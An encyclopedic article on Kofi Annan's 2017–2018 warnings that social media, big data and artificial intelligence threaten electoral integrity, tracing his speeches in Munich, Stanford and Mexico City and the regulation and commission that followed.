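# Kofi Annan's warnings about digital technology, AI and democracy, 2017–2018

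## Annan's work on elections and his view of technology before 2018

Kofi Annan, a Ghanaian diplomat, was Secretary-General of the United Nations from 1997 to 2006 and shared the 2001 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. In February 2018, six months before his death, he warned that social media and the mass collection of personal data could undermine elections, and briefly discussed artificial intelligence. He promised that a commission of politicians and technologists would propose remedies, and it reported in January 2020. Annan came to the subject through his work on elections, a central concern of his later years. Until 2018, he mostly spoke of digital technology as potentially helpful.

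### Elections after the UN

Annan, a graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first black African to head the UN, as MIT News noted. In 2007 he set up the Kofi Annan Foundation in Geneva, whose work includes mediating in political crises and advising governments on elections. He later chaired the Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. He died on 18 August 2018, aged 80, after a short illness, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Digital Journal.

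In *Deepening democracy*, an essay for the Elders' website, Annan (2013) used Kenya as an example of the harm a bad election can do. He put the toll of the violence after its disputed presidential election of December 2007 at 1,300 dead and more than 600,000 displaced. Ghana, his own country, was his opposite example. It went through a cycle of coups after independence in 1957, then settled into regular elections and transfers of power. Annan credited the new legitimacy of its institutions with making responsive government and economic growth possible.

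In 2010 his foundation joined with International IDEA, a Stockholm-based intergovernmental body that supports democracy, to convene the Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security. It consisted of former leaders and policy experts and is called the 2012 commission here, after the year of its report. (Annan himself later gave 2012 as the year he convened it.) The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Deepening Democracy* (2017), a summary of that report, names five obstacles to a sound election:

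- weak rule of law
- electoral authorities that lack competence or independence
- a style of party competition in which losers have no security
- barriers that keep women, minorities and other groups from taking part
- uncontrolled and secret political money

None of the five is about digital technology. The closest point in the summary is a recommendation that citizens' groups monitor the media's accountability, diversity and independence.

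Annan's own argument rests mostly on the third obstacle. The commission described democracy as a "mutual security system" among rivals and a single election as "one play in a repeated game". The winner gains authority to govern, while the loser keeps personal safety, political rights and a chance to win next time, and so has a reason to accept defeat. Where the winner takes everything, a candidate who expects ruin after losing may prefer to fight. Annan therefore wrote in his foreword that defeated candidates must accept the result however disappointed they feel. In a February 2018 article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, Annan (2018) made the broader argument that leaders change peacefully only through elections that the population generally accepts as fair. In *Kofi Annan*, an interview from the same year, he told the magazine editor Nathan Gardels that citizens who do not believe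 they can remove their leaders by voting "will find other ways".

Acceptance is an awkward standard on its own, because a losing candidate can reject an honest count and a badly informed public can accept a rigged one. The commission's formal definition avoids this problem by describing only how officials run the election: on the basis of universal suffrage and political equality, with professional, impartial and open administration throughout the electoral cycle. But in its report the commission also calls for voters to have confidence in the people who organise the vote. An election can therefore fail because officials run it dishonestly, or because voters don't believe officials who ran it honestly. Social media are most obviously relevant to the second kind of failure.

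The commission recommended a new organisation, Electoral Integrity International, that would publish assessments of electoral malpractice and put pressure on governments that fall short, as Transparency International does for corruption. In 2013 Annan instead launched the Electoral Integrity Initiative, an informal network of election specialists and senior public figures. Its early members included Madeleine Albright, the former US Secretary of State, and Olusegun Obasanjo, the former president of Nigeria. The initiative sends well-connected people to talk to political leaders before votes that could turn violent, and it works on policies for electoral reform. Its best-known case is Nigeria in 2015, where it brokered the Abuja Accord between the incumbent president and his main rival ahead of a peaceful transfer of power. The foundation credits the accord with easing the handover, but this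 is an assessment of its own work and does not separate the accord's effect from other factors that kept the peace.

Elections remained a large part of the Kofi Annan Foundation's work. The elections programme cost 961,000 Swiss francs in 2017, or 27% of all spending, according to the foundation's *How we work for peace and how you can support us*. The foundation spent more only on Annan's advisory commission on Rakhine State, the part of Myanmar where many of the Rohingya minority lived. In the interview with Gardels, Annan called the integrity of elections his "primary focus".

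### The terms of the debate

From here on, "electoral integrity" means both parts of Annan's view, that an election is honestly run and that voters and losing candidates can accept it as fair. The other terms come from the argument about the internet.

Big data means very large collections of records about people's behaviour, such as what they search for, where they carry their phones and which posts they stop to read. Platforms, phones and other devices gather these records during ordinary use. One political use of them is microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. A campaign sorts voters by what the records suggest about them, writes several messages, and pays a platform to show each message only to its intended audience. A pensioner may see a promise about pensions while the family next door sees an attack on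 immigration. Opponents and reporters may never learn that a microtargeted message exists, so they may have no chance to answer it as they could a poster in the street. A speech published by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, lists disinformation, micro-targeted advertising and the trade in big data as ways in which social media can blur the line between democratic debate and illegitimate interference.

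An echo chamber is an online space where people mostly see opinions they already hold. They may have chosen like-minded company, or the platform's software may keep showing them posts similar to ones they liked. Bots are automated accounts, and trolls are people, some of them paid, who post to provoke or mislead. With enough of either, a small group can appear to be a crowd. Disinformation is false information spread on purpose. Annan mostly said "fake news", a looser phrase that people also apply to honest errors and to reporting they dislike.

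### Technology as a help, 2015–2016

On 30 October 2015 Annan returned to MIT for the anniversary symposium of its Media Lab, a research laboratory known for experimental technology. The MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab 30th Anniversary* (2015) lists him among the afternoon's speakers. In a short, hopeful speech, Annan said that technology and political will could together help to solve the world's crises, and he went through a series of problems to show why technology was no use without political will.

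Annan put elections near the top of his list of uses for technology. He thought electronic systems for registering and identifying voters and counting votes could increase trust in countries with a record of fraud, but would achieve nothing if the people in power refused to accept the result. He also thought that better seeds and irrigation could turn Africa into a food exporter, given fair trade rules, and that the internet could bring teaching to places without schools. In his view, big data could forecast the spread of a virus from how often people searched online for words such as "flu", and predict the movements of refugees so that relief workers had time to prepare.

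In one sentence near the end, however, Annan warned that without a policy framework to prevent the abuse of big data, "our privacy, indeed our liberty, will be in danger". This was a small part of his later warning. He did not say who might abuse the data or how, and he did not connect the danger with elections, which he had discussed earlier only as something that computers could improve. The remark seems to have made little impression. Pandey (2015), in *Media Lab celebrates 30th anniversary with star-studded symposium*, covered the event for MIT's student newspaper and reported only Annan's main point, that technology does not free people from leadership.

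Annan did not mention technology six months later either, when he opened a panel discussion in Geneva about the poor reputation of elections. In *Are elections giving democracy a bad name?*, Annan (2016) discussed money and special interests, populists who compete in elections while attacking the legitimacy of the system, the gap between rich and poor, and hostility to refugees and migrants. He spoke on 3 May 2016, a few weeks before the British referendum on leaving the European Union and six months before Donald Trump's first election as US president.

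### Artificial intelligence and lost jobs

In 2017, Annan discussed artificial intelligence as a cause of unemployment. The Associated Press's editorial board interviewed him at its New York headquarters with three other Elders (Mary Robinson, Gro Harlem Brundtland and Lakhdar Brahimi). The agency wrote at least two stories from the interview. One is *Ex-UN chief Annan is worried about lost jobs and leadership* (2017), on the website of WTVQ, a Kentucky television station. A photo caption there dates the interview to Monday 8 May 2017. The other is West Hawaii Today's *Former UN chief concerned by Trump’s go-it-alone policies* (2017), published two days later.

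Annan complained that politicians were blaming the wrong causes for job losses. In the agency's paraphrase, he wanted mainstream leaders to explain that innovation and artificial intelligence, not China and Mexico, were taking away jobs. He gave the example of a welder who earns $25 an hour and whose work a robot can do for $2 an hour, "and it doesn't need health care". Neither story gives a source for these figures, and a welding robot need not involve artificial intelligence. Like many people in 2017, Annan used "innovation", "robot" and "artificial intelligence" more or less interchangeably for machines that replace workers.

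Annan compared the moment to the industrial revolution and the Second World War, when governments had built safety nets and welfare programmes. He wanted leaders to promise retraining to people who had lost their livelihoods, and he worried that politicians had instead promised jobs that would not return. The next time, he said, "people will be angrier, and we may see civil unrest". In this account, artificial intelligence threatens political stability through its effect on wages and through broken promises. In the published stories, he says nothing about machines that watch voters or shape what they read.

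### Athens, September 2017

Annan's fullest account before 2018 of what he thought was wrong with democracy was a lecture he gave on 13 September 2017 at the Athens Democracy Forum, to which the New York Times had invited him. He spoke of a "crisis of confidence" and gave three causes (Annan, 2017).

The first cause Annan gave was inequality. Globalisation had enriched a few while middle- and working-class incomes in rich countries stagnated, and he borrowed Aristotle's idea that a democracy needs a middle class larger than both the rich and the poor. The second cause was the apparent powerlessness of governments. Greek voters had elected the Syriza party to end austerity, but austerity continued, and after 2008 the US government had rescued the banks while millions of families lost their homes. The last cause was doubt about whether democracies were effective. People in poorer countries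 had noticed that China had built the Three Gorges Dam and thousands of kilometres of railway while American plans to renew infrastructure stalled in Congress.

Annan mentioned technology once in this diagnosis, in his point about inequality, when he said that livelihoods were becoming more vulnerable to "technological change and global competition". Four months earlier he had been more inclined to distinguish between the two. Technology plays a larger part in his remedies, since he wanted states to use new technologies and management methods to become less bureaucratic and more responsive to ordinary families.

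Towards the end of his remarks in Athens, Annan did mention online manipulation. He said that democracy's enemies were spending billions to undermine it, and that armies of state-financed trolls were creating "AstroTurf movements", campaigns that imitate a spontaneous popular cause. He described the trolls as successors to the propaganda of fascism and communism, and he proposed an old remedy as well, that democracies should promote liberal ideas with more money and conviction. He blamed hostile governments and did not yet criticise the design of social media. He named no platform and proposed no rules for any.

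### The last months of 2017

Two speeches that November suggest that his general view of digital technology had hardly changed. On the 10th he addressed AdAsia, a congress of the Asian advertising industry, at the invitation of Indonesia's association of advertising companies. Annan (2017) told the delegates that the rise of digital technology gave marketers a chance to help close the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to such technology. He also asked them to use their influence over consumers to promote sustainable products. He did not mention political advertising or personal data, although microtargeting borrows the industry's methods.

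The other speech, in November, was to the world congress of Junior Chamber International, an organisation for young leaders. Annan (2017) described social media as one of the tools that help young people "shine a light on human rights abuses" and bring justice to the victims. He also said that polarisation was rising, that trust in institutions was eroding and that populists were exploiting people's fears, but he did not connect these trends with social media, as he would three months later. Both speeches were short addresses to friendly hosts on other subjects, so his silence about online dangers is weak evidence that he did not see them. His praise is better evidence of his views, because nothing obliged him to offer it.

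The change came around the turn of 2018. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Supporting Democracy and Elections with Integrity*, a review of its work in 2017, lists new technologies and social media among the challenges facing elections and announces a high-level commission on the subject for 2018. It also mentions that Annan spoke about threats to democracy at events throughout 2017, so he may have tried out parts of the argument earlier. The first known full version of the argument is the speech that Annan (2018) gave in February 2018 at the Technical University of Munich, during the city's annual security conference. He said there that the issues he was raising "were not even on the radar screen five years ago", and they were indeed absent from the five challenges his earlier commission had identified in 2012.

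## The warning he gave in Munich and repeated in 2018

On the evening of 15 February 2018, the day before the Munich Security Conference opened, Annan spoke to more than 1,000 people at the Technical University of Munich. The university had announced the talk as "Visions for Challenged Democracies", part of a lecture series organised by its students. The Elders' *Elders at the Munich Security Conference 2018* (2018) gives the title as "Has information technology become a threat to democracy?", which fits his narrower subject better. A shorter version, "How IT Threatens Democracy", came out the next day, according to Project Syndicate's *Kofi A. Annan, 1938-2018*, an online collection of his articles. The two texts share much of their wording, but the speech has more examples.

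### From protesters' tool to governments' tool

Annan (2018) began with the hopes people had once placed in social media. Twitter and Facebook had played a key part in uprisings in Iran in 2009, the Arab world in 2011 and Ukraine in 2013. They connected people in countries that restricted public meetings and free speech, and they drew the young into politics after years of apathy. Authoritarian governments became afraid and cracked down, because their "analogue security establishments" could not reach this new world.

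Annan thought they need not have worried. He said most of the uprisings failed because they lacked effective political leadership, and the older political and military organisations regained control. His wording allows for exceptions such as Ukraine, where protesters drove the president from office. At MIT in 2015 he had argued that technology achieves little without political will. He repeated the point on Twitter on 16 February, calling social media "only a tool" in a message that The Elders reproduced. If leadership and organisation determine what people can do with a network, then a government with money, staff and a chain of command may get more out of it than a crowd can. Annan did not state this inference, but the next step in his argument depends on something like it.

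Annan said governments began "domesticating the internet" by hiring armies of hackers and trolls, then used the same methods abroad once they had mastered them at home. His main example was Russia, which faced allegations of covert social media campaigns around elections in Ukraine, France, Germany and the United States. He cited Facebook's estimate that Russian posts and paid advertisements had reached 126 million Americans, about 40% of the population. Facebook's general counsel had been more cautious, telling a Senate committee that about 126 million people "may have been served" such content over two years (Stretch, 2017, *Testimony of Colin Stretch*).

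Annan did not treat Russia as the only culprit. He recalled Russia's own accusations that the West had helped stir up the "Colour Revolutions" in Georgia and Ukraine, and he cited a study that counted 117 elections in which Russia or the United States had intervened, mostly during the Cold War. He thought foreign meddling was old and only the means had changed. Five months earlier in Athens, he had described state-financed trolls simply as a weapon of democracy's enemies.

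### Damage from within

Annan also described a threat to democracy that does not require a foreign enemy. He said that internet users are "gradually corralled" into small ideological echo chambers, which strengthen their biases and leave fewer chances for healthy debate. The resulting political polarisation makes it harder for leaders to reach the compromises on which democratic politics depends. He did not say whether users sort themselves into these groups or the platforms' software sorts them, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

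He added that false stories spread virally and usually feed fear and rage, and that readers struggle to tell sincere opinions from the output of trolls and bots. Hate speech, terrorist appeals, and racial and sexual harassment had also appeared online, and in some cases led to violence. Annan listed these harms briefly, without asking whether they had the same causes. He connected them by arguing that they all damaged trust, first in information and institutions, and ultimately in democracy.

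This part of the warning overlaps with his older work on elections. Where facts are missing, he said, "the mere possibility of manipulation fuels conspiracy theories". Citizens who suspect that someone has tampered with an election may decide that their votes do not count, and he asked what the point of voting would then be. This part assumes less than the others, because a troll campaign that changes no votes can still do harm if voters hear of it and assume that it worked. By the same reasoning, an exaggerated warning about manipulation can also do harm, which Annan did not discuss.

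Suspicion is also useful to politicians. The 2012 commission had wanted losing candidates to have good reasons to accept defeat, and a plausible story about hackers or trolls gives them a reason to refuse. In *Elections and Democracy in a Digital Age*, posted on the foundation's website in spring 2018, O'Brien distinguished competitors who use technology to gain votes from actors who want to discredit the election itself. He noted that the two can overlap. A candidate who cannot win may use technology for the old tactic of attacking the legitimacy of the process.

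### Jakarta, Kenya and the poorer democracies

To present the problem as global, Annan gave two cases from developing countries in the speech, though not in the article. One was the 2017 election for governor of Jakarta. He said that inflammatory "fake news" on social media had mobilised sectarian loyalties and greatly increased tension between communities. The incumbent governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, known as Ahok, was a Christian of Chinese descent in a mostly Muslim city. Lim (2017) also found that Ahok's opponents made heavy use of social media and that sectarianism and racism played a significant part. But Lim agreed with another scholar that the election had revealed how elite political forces used religion for their own ends, which suggests that politicians chose to inflame the conflict and social media spread it.

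The other case was Kenya, where Annan said social media had stoked hostility between political and ethnic groups during the 2017 elections. He also mentioned allegations that hackers had broken into the electoral commission's servers to alter the result. He left out the court case, which illustrates his point about missing facts better than anything in the speech. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's re-election largely because the commission refused to open its computer system to investigation, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The judges said this refusal meant they had to accept opposition leader Raila Odinga's claim that someone had interfered with the data. The suspicion remained because officials kept their servers closed, and better conduct on social media would not have removed it.

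Annan concluded from such cases that poorer democracies were the most exposed. He argued that if the most technically advanced countries could not protect their elections, countries with less know-how would find it even harder, and that smartphones and social media were spreading "like wildfire" in those countries. This argument is incomplete if it rests on technical skill alone, because a country that counts paper ballots by hand has fewer computers to attack.

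He gave Gardels a better reason that spring when he said that newer democracies often lack strong institutions and a free press. In a speech in Mexico City, Annan (2018) also cited weak rule of law and democratic values that had only recently taken root. A false rumour of fraud is more dangerous where voters trust no court, newspaper or election office to refute it.

### The passage on artificial intelligence

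Annan used the words "artificial intelligence" once in the Munich speech, in a passage of about 120 words near the end. He said that social media could be the start of a slippery slope towards an Orwellian world in which "big data gets manipulated by Big Brother", the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*. He said the novel might no longer be fiction, given the sensors in phones and smart watches, the big data they collect and "the rapid advances in artificial intelligence". He asked who would own the data, how it would be used, whether its use would require people's consent, and who would be accountable. He ended the passage by saying that some authoritarian regimes were already using these developments to control their populations on a scale never imagined before. He named no country, company or AI system.

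Annan also did not explain what artificial intelligence adds to the sensors and the data. Presumably he meant that software can search and sort far more records than any secret police could read, which would let a government watch a whole population at once. His fear here is that people who already have power will use AI for surveillance. He did not discuss machines that write propaganda or imitate a politician's voice, or suggest that people might lose control of AI.

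Annan's own text in the article does not mention artificial intelligence. The phrase about rapid advances in artificial intelligence remains only in the summary that Project Syndicate printed above the text. The site's collection of his articles also lists social media, big data and artificial intelligence as the article's subjects. Editors usually write such descriptions, and a reader who saw only these would think that AI was a main subject of the article.

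In the closing paragraphs of the article, Annan warns instead of a world where millions of sensors in phones and other devices collect data "and make us vulnerable to manipulation". In the speech Big Brother manipulates data, but in the article the people whose data others collect can themselves be manipulated, which is closer to the worry about microtargeting. Annan also changed his questions from what will happen to what the rules should be. In Munich he asked who *will* own the data; in the article he asked who *should* own it, whether its use by others *should* require consent, and to whom the users of data are accountable.

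In this passage, Annan expanded on his 2015 remark at MIT that the abuse of big data endangered privacy and liberty. He added sensors and artificial intelligence, and identified the authoritarian state as the abuser. The Kofi Annan Foundation's announcement of the new commission also mentions the "surveillance capabilities inherent to new technologies" alongside interference in elections.

Annan's older concern about machines and work also came up that evening. TUM's *Do social media pose a threat to democracy?* lists future job losses from digitalisation and automation among the hard issues a healthy democracy has to debate. In his 2017 Associated Press interview, Annan had discussed artificial intelligence only in relation to work.

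### The discussion with Eric Schmidt

On Friday 16 February, Annan raised the subject at the conference itself, in a discussion with Eric Schmidt, who had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and was now technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. The Wilson Center's *Jane Harman Speaks at Munich Security Conference* lists the session as a "fireside chat" moderated by Harman, who headed the Washington research institute. The session opened a series on technology's impact on democracy. *Does technology threaten democracy?* (2018), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, also covers remarks by Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

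Annan went back to the failed uprisings, using Egypt as his example. Protesters who organised on Twitter and Facebook helped bring down Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but without leadership the revolution failed and the army returned. The new rulers, he said, were "doing things that Mubarak couldn't even think of". He again asked whether social media were instruments of emancipation or of control.

In DW's account, the speakers who discussed artificial intelligence came from the technology companies. Schmidt said that AI would lower prices, lengthen lives and improve health care. He accepted that it came with "issues" that people had to minimise, but reminded the audience of its "overwhelming benefit". Stamos was more guarded. He thought it was a mistake to believe that anyone could build AI without bias, because a system reflects the prejudices of its makers and especially those in its training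 data. He pointed to a study of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to help decide sentences and parole. In the study, the program's predictions were no more accurate than those of people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

The possibility of losing control of AI came up at the conference, and Schmidt answered the questions about it. According to Defense News (2018), he told the audience that "movie-inspired death scenarios" were one to two decades away and that people should worry about them "in a while". When pressed, he said that humans would remain in charge of AI "for the rest of time". The two answers seem inconsistent, since the first only puts the danger in the future and the second rules it out. Schmidt still wanted limits on AI because he thought it made too many errors for life-critical decisions, and he would not have put it in charge of military command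 and control.

Schmidt's list of benefits does not address the worry Annan had raised at the university the night before. A technology can improve medicine and also help a police state track its citizens, and the medical benefits do not protect dissidents. Annan accepted the benefits and had praised big data at MIT for its power to forecast epidemics. He wanted to know who would hold the data and who could call those holders to account. Neither news report describes the two men arguing about this.

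### After Cambridge Analytica

A month later, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. The FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, later found that the company had deceptively harvested information from tens of millions of users to profile and target voters. In Munich Annan had associated the abuse of big data mainly with authoritarian states, but Cambridge Analytica was a private firm that collected data to influence voters in democracies.

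Annan's own remarks shifted a little in the same direction. At Stanford University on 1 May, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked him whether he trusted companies such as Facebook to regulate themselves. Annan mostly discussed regulation, but ended by worrying about how much information companies held on people. "What happens to the privacy of individuals?" he asked, as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Former UN Secretary General Kofi Annan talks illiberal democracies, election issues* (2018).

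Three weeks later, on 23 May, Annan spoke at the headquarters of Mexico's National Electoral Institute, which runs the country's elections. He said "recent revelations" had drawn attention to "the vulnerability of the individual voter in the age of big data". Many people, he added, now wondered whether technology threatened democracy instead of saving it. He did not identify the revelations, but he almost certainly meant Cambridge Analytica, which O'Brien had described with the same phrase on the foundation's website. In Munich he had spoken of whole populations under surveillance and of users in echo chambers, but here he was concerned with the individual voter whose data somebody holds. This is the closest any of his known texts comes to discussing microtargeting, though he did not describe how a campaign would use the data or ask whether such methods work.

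As a local example, he also cited agitators inside and outside Mexico who had been spreading fake polls, misleading information and malicious rumours online since the start of the country's campaign. He thought the accusations and denials that followed added to the tension before the vote on 1 July. Fake polls fit his argument about trust, because if a false poll shows a candidate comfortably ahead, the candidate's supporters have a reason to suspect fraud when an honest count goes the other way.

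In Mexico City, Annan first discussed violence and organised crime, noting that killers had targeted dozens of politicians, candidates and their relatives since the campaign began. He then turned to the falling support for democracy in Latin America. The first cause he gave was inequality, because where wealth is concentrated, he said, so are political power and influence. He discussed social media only after this, and said he was raising it partly because the challenge was relatively recent. He did not mention artificial intelligence.

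In his interview with Gardels for The WorldPost, a week after visiting Silicon Valley, Annan had said that inequality and the aftermath of the financial crisis were driving polarisation, and that populists exploited the resulting fears. Social media acted as "a catalyst and booster", but he thought the polarisation was often just as present in traditional media. He cited a new report by his foundation, which found that the greatest threats to democracy in Southeast Asia were populists, illicit campaign money and identity politics. Social media gave new "speed, reach and volume" to manipulated data, hate speech and fake news, which had been part of elections since democracy began.

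A catalyst speeds up a reaction between substances that are already present, so if Annan's comparison is right, cleaner platforms would slow polarisation without ending it, and the same app would do more harm in a country with deep grievances than in a contented one. This claim is more modest than the one he made in Munich, where he said that echo chambers foster polarisation and did not mention inequality. It is also closer to his 2017 Athens lecture, in which inequality came first. O'Brien reasoned similarly about the United States. He thought its elections would probably be less susceptible to fake news and misleading advertisements if it had stronger rules on campaign finance.

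## What he asked governments and companies to do, and what followed

Annan's proposals in Munich were short and mostly tentative. He said that the printing press, radio and television had all been revolutionary in their day, and that even the most liberal democracies had gradually regulated them. He therefore suggested, as "one solution", that governments regulate social media much as they do the older media, with equivalent requirements on transparency, accountability and tax. He was firmer in the Project Syndicate article, writing that "we must now consider how" to do this. He did not explain in either text what the tax rules should be or how they would help elections.

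The comparison with older media works best for advertising, because television stations and social networks both take money to show political messages and can record who paid. It works less well for ordinary posts, which no editor reads before publication. Annan cited a figure of more than 500,000 Facebook comments a minute and accepted that this volume made policing hard. He thought better algorithms and more monitoring might help. He noted that Facebook had agreed to hire a few thousand people for the task and might need many more if other countries followed Germany's example.

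He doubted that national laws would be enough. Smaller and poorer countries could not resist the companies as strongly, and much of the data was stored outside the country that wanted to regulate it. In the speech he concluded that new international norms "may be necessary", then asked whether countries with very different politics could agree where to draw the line. In the article he wrote only "whether or not new international norms are necessary", and the question about agreement does not appear. An editor may have cut it for length, so the change is weak evidence that he had become less keen on new norms. The question was a good one, because a government that jails its critics can sign a text against harmful content as readily as one that protects them.

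In both texts Annan warned that open societies could overreact and damage the freedoms that justify their existence. He told the Munich audience that the debate over Germany's new law had illustrated the risk to free expression. He proposed going back to "first principles: equality, inclusion, accountability, and transparency". He did not say what to do when these principles conflict with free speech or with each other.

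Annan did not want to treat the big companies as villains, because so few firms controlled social media that an agreement with the major ones could fix much of the system. In the article he left out this defence and wrote that a few major players "hold our fate in their hands". He still wanted them to cooperate, but relying on cooperation has a weakness, since a company can withdraw it.

His last request was to voters. He said no amount of regulation would remove malevolent forces from politics, so people should check sources, not believe everything they read, and engage with others whose opinions they did not share. This advice appears only in his speech to a university audience.

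### Stanford and Facebook, May 2018

Annan became more specific in California that spring. At Stanford on 1 May, he answered Fukuyama's question about self-regulation by saying that "some form of national regulation is necessary". According to The Stanford Daily, he encouraged the companies to work with governments on rules that would let them perform while protecting society and individual rights. This is compatible with his doubts in Munich, because national laws can be necessary without being sufficient. Companies that help write the rules may write them to suit themselves, a risk he is not reported to have discussed.

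Two days later he appeared on stage before Facebook's employees. Chris Cox, the company's chief product officer, asked him how Facebook could help protect elections. According to Ingram's Reuters report, *Ex-U.N. chief Annan tells Facebook to move faster on hate speech*, Annan said the company should look for societies where people were likely to put out "poisonous messages" and monitor the language there. When it saw trouble developing, it could send in a "rapid reaction group" to advise the electoral commission or others involved.

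Annan had Myanmar in mind as well as elections. Nearly 700,000 Rohingya had fled from there to Bangladesh since the previous August, and UN investigators had said in March that Facebook had played a role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Annan, who had led the advisory commission on Rakhine State, told the employees that social media might have made the crisis worse. He asked whether someone could have disrupted the messages at some point. Cox replied that the company was taking this very seriously. Ingram noted that Facebook had more than 7,500 people reviewing posts at the time, but the company admitted that it was short of policy staff in Myanmar.

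When Annan retold the idea to Gardels, he described a team that would respond to bots, trolls or fake news and alert electoral commissions or other authorities before the problem got out of control. The proposal resembles the pre-election missions of his Electoral Integrity Initiative. He apparently wanted Facebook to do something similar with its data.

That autumn Facebook did set up an election "war room", but at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, and for the elections in Brazil and the United States. In a September 2018 press briefing, *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections*, Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran Facebook's elections work, said the room would bring together engineers, lawyers, data scientists and threat analysts to make decisions in real time. He said it resulted from the company's own exercises, in which staff had rehearsed responding to a surge in voter suppression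 or in election posts from pages run abroad.

No known evidence connects the war room with Annan's suggestion. He wanted advisers for the authorities in fragile countries, while the war room made decisions about Facebook's own services. Facebook's work with Brazilian officials was closer to his idea. Its staff had met more than 1,000 judges, prosecutors and clerks in 14 states, but that work had begun at the start of the year, before he spoke.

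### The Honest Ads Act

Annan cited two pieces of legislation as examples of what governments could do. One was an American bill, the Honest Ads Act, which its sponsors hoped to pass before the November 2018 midterm elections but did not. Senators reintroduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and each time it got no further than the Senate's rules committee, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.1989 in Other Congresses*. The 2023 House version also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Honest Ads Act* (2023). The tracker BillTrack50 (2023) lists the 2023 Senate bill as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

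The bill would extend the disclosure rules for political advertisements on television, on radio and in print to paid online messages. Large platforms would have to name the buyer on each advertisement, keep a public file of advertisements and buyers, and make reasonable efforts to keep foreign buyers out. In *Warner, Klobuchar, Graham Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Transparency and Accountability* (2023), published by his office, Senator Mark Warner acknowledged that key platforms had adopted some of these measures voluntarily, but he still wanted a law because companies had recently reversed other policies against misinformation and incitement.

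Regulators achieved part of the bill's purpose without Congress. On 1 December 2022 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, extended its disclaimer rules to most online political advertisements. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2023), welcomed the rule but called it too small a step. The rule exempts some advertisements, the commission may enforce it weakly, and only Congress can widen the statute behind it.

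In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna took up a narrower problem when they reintroduced a bill to prohibit campaign advertisements that use AI-generated content to fraudulently misrepresent candidates (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill*, 2026). Annan had not discussed such advertisements.

### From Germany's law to the European Union's

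Annan's other example was Germany's Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG). He said it gave companies 24 hours to remove hate speech and fake news, and let the government fine them up to €50 million if they failed. He was right about the fine but described the removal rules too broadly. The 24-hour limit applied only to "manifestly unlawful" content and started when a user complained. Companies generally had seven days to remove other unlawful content. The act covered only content that broke listed sections of the criminal code, such as those on incitement to hatred and defamation, so false news that broke none of them could stay online.

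His worry about free expression was better founded. The Kofi Annan Commission, which he convened, took it up in *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020). The commission argued that the short deadline left platforms no time to judge a post in its political and cultural context and gave them a reason to remove too much. It also pointed to copycat laws in Russia and Venezuela. Such a law can become a tool of censorship when a country without independent courts adopts it.

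The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, took over most of the German law's role, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May. The EU act requires platforms to handle complaints about illegal content promptly and carefully, but sets no general 24-hour deadline. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The act partly answers Annan's point about enforcement, because companies cannot easily ignore a market the size of the EU, but it does little directly for the poorer countries he worried about.

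A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It defines political advertisements and requires them to carry a label showing who paid, how much, which vote they concern and whether the advertiser targeted them. Advertisers may target people online only with personal data collected from those people, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions, and it bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. These rules are close to what Annan wanted when he asked whether the use of people's data should require their consent.

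Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both withdrew in autumn 2025, around the time the rules took effect. Both complained of legal uncertainty and requirements they considered impractical. Their withdrawal removed a channel for microtargeting, but it also removed the advertisements that the new labels would have explained. Politicians can still post without paying, and the platforms' software helps decide who sees those posts. Small parties lose a cheap way to reach voters, which the Annan Commission had listed as a benefit of online advertising.

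### The Annan Commission

Annan intended his new commission to work out the details he had left open. In Mexico City, he listed some of the questions he would set it: what opportunities digital technology offered citizens, especially the young, to take part in democracy, how to make its use in elections more transparent and accountable, and how to protect "the integrity of information" in elections. *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age*, from the Kofi Annan Foundation, kept the first two almost unchanged in its list of guiding questions and added one about political finance.

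The commission first met at Stanford from 14 to 16 January 2019, five months after Annan's death, and the Kofi Annan Foundation (2019) named it after him. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, chaired it. Stephen Stedman, a Stanford political scientist who had helped host Annan's visit in May, became its secretary-general and ran a small secretariat there with the foundation. The other members included Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, the Kenyan technology investor Ory Okolloh, and Alex Stamos, who had left Facebook since speaking in Munich. The conclusions are the commission's, and Annan might not have agreed with all of them.

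Facebook and Twitter were among the funders, alongside the Austrian government and several foundations and donors. The Kofi Annan Foundation said that funders had no say in the findings. The text shows little deference to them and accuses the large platforms of letting hate speech and disinformation go viral, denying evidence of harm and conducting "smear campaigns against critics". This criticism does not rule out the possibility that funders influenced which remedies the members considered.

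The commission published its report in Davos on 23 January 2020 (Oluoch, 2020). It also presented the findings at that year's Munich Security Conference (DW, 2020), where Annan had announced the project two years earlier.

Its members were more cautious about blaming social media than Annan had been in Munich. They concluded that polarisation and distrust had begun to grow before the internet, and that social media intensified large-scale polarisation without causing it. This is close to the "catalyst" that Annan had described to Gardels. They also found the research on echo chambers inconclusive, partly because the companies had not given scholars the data they needed.

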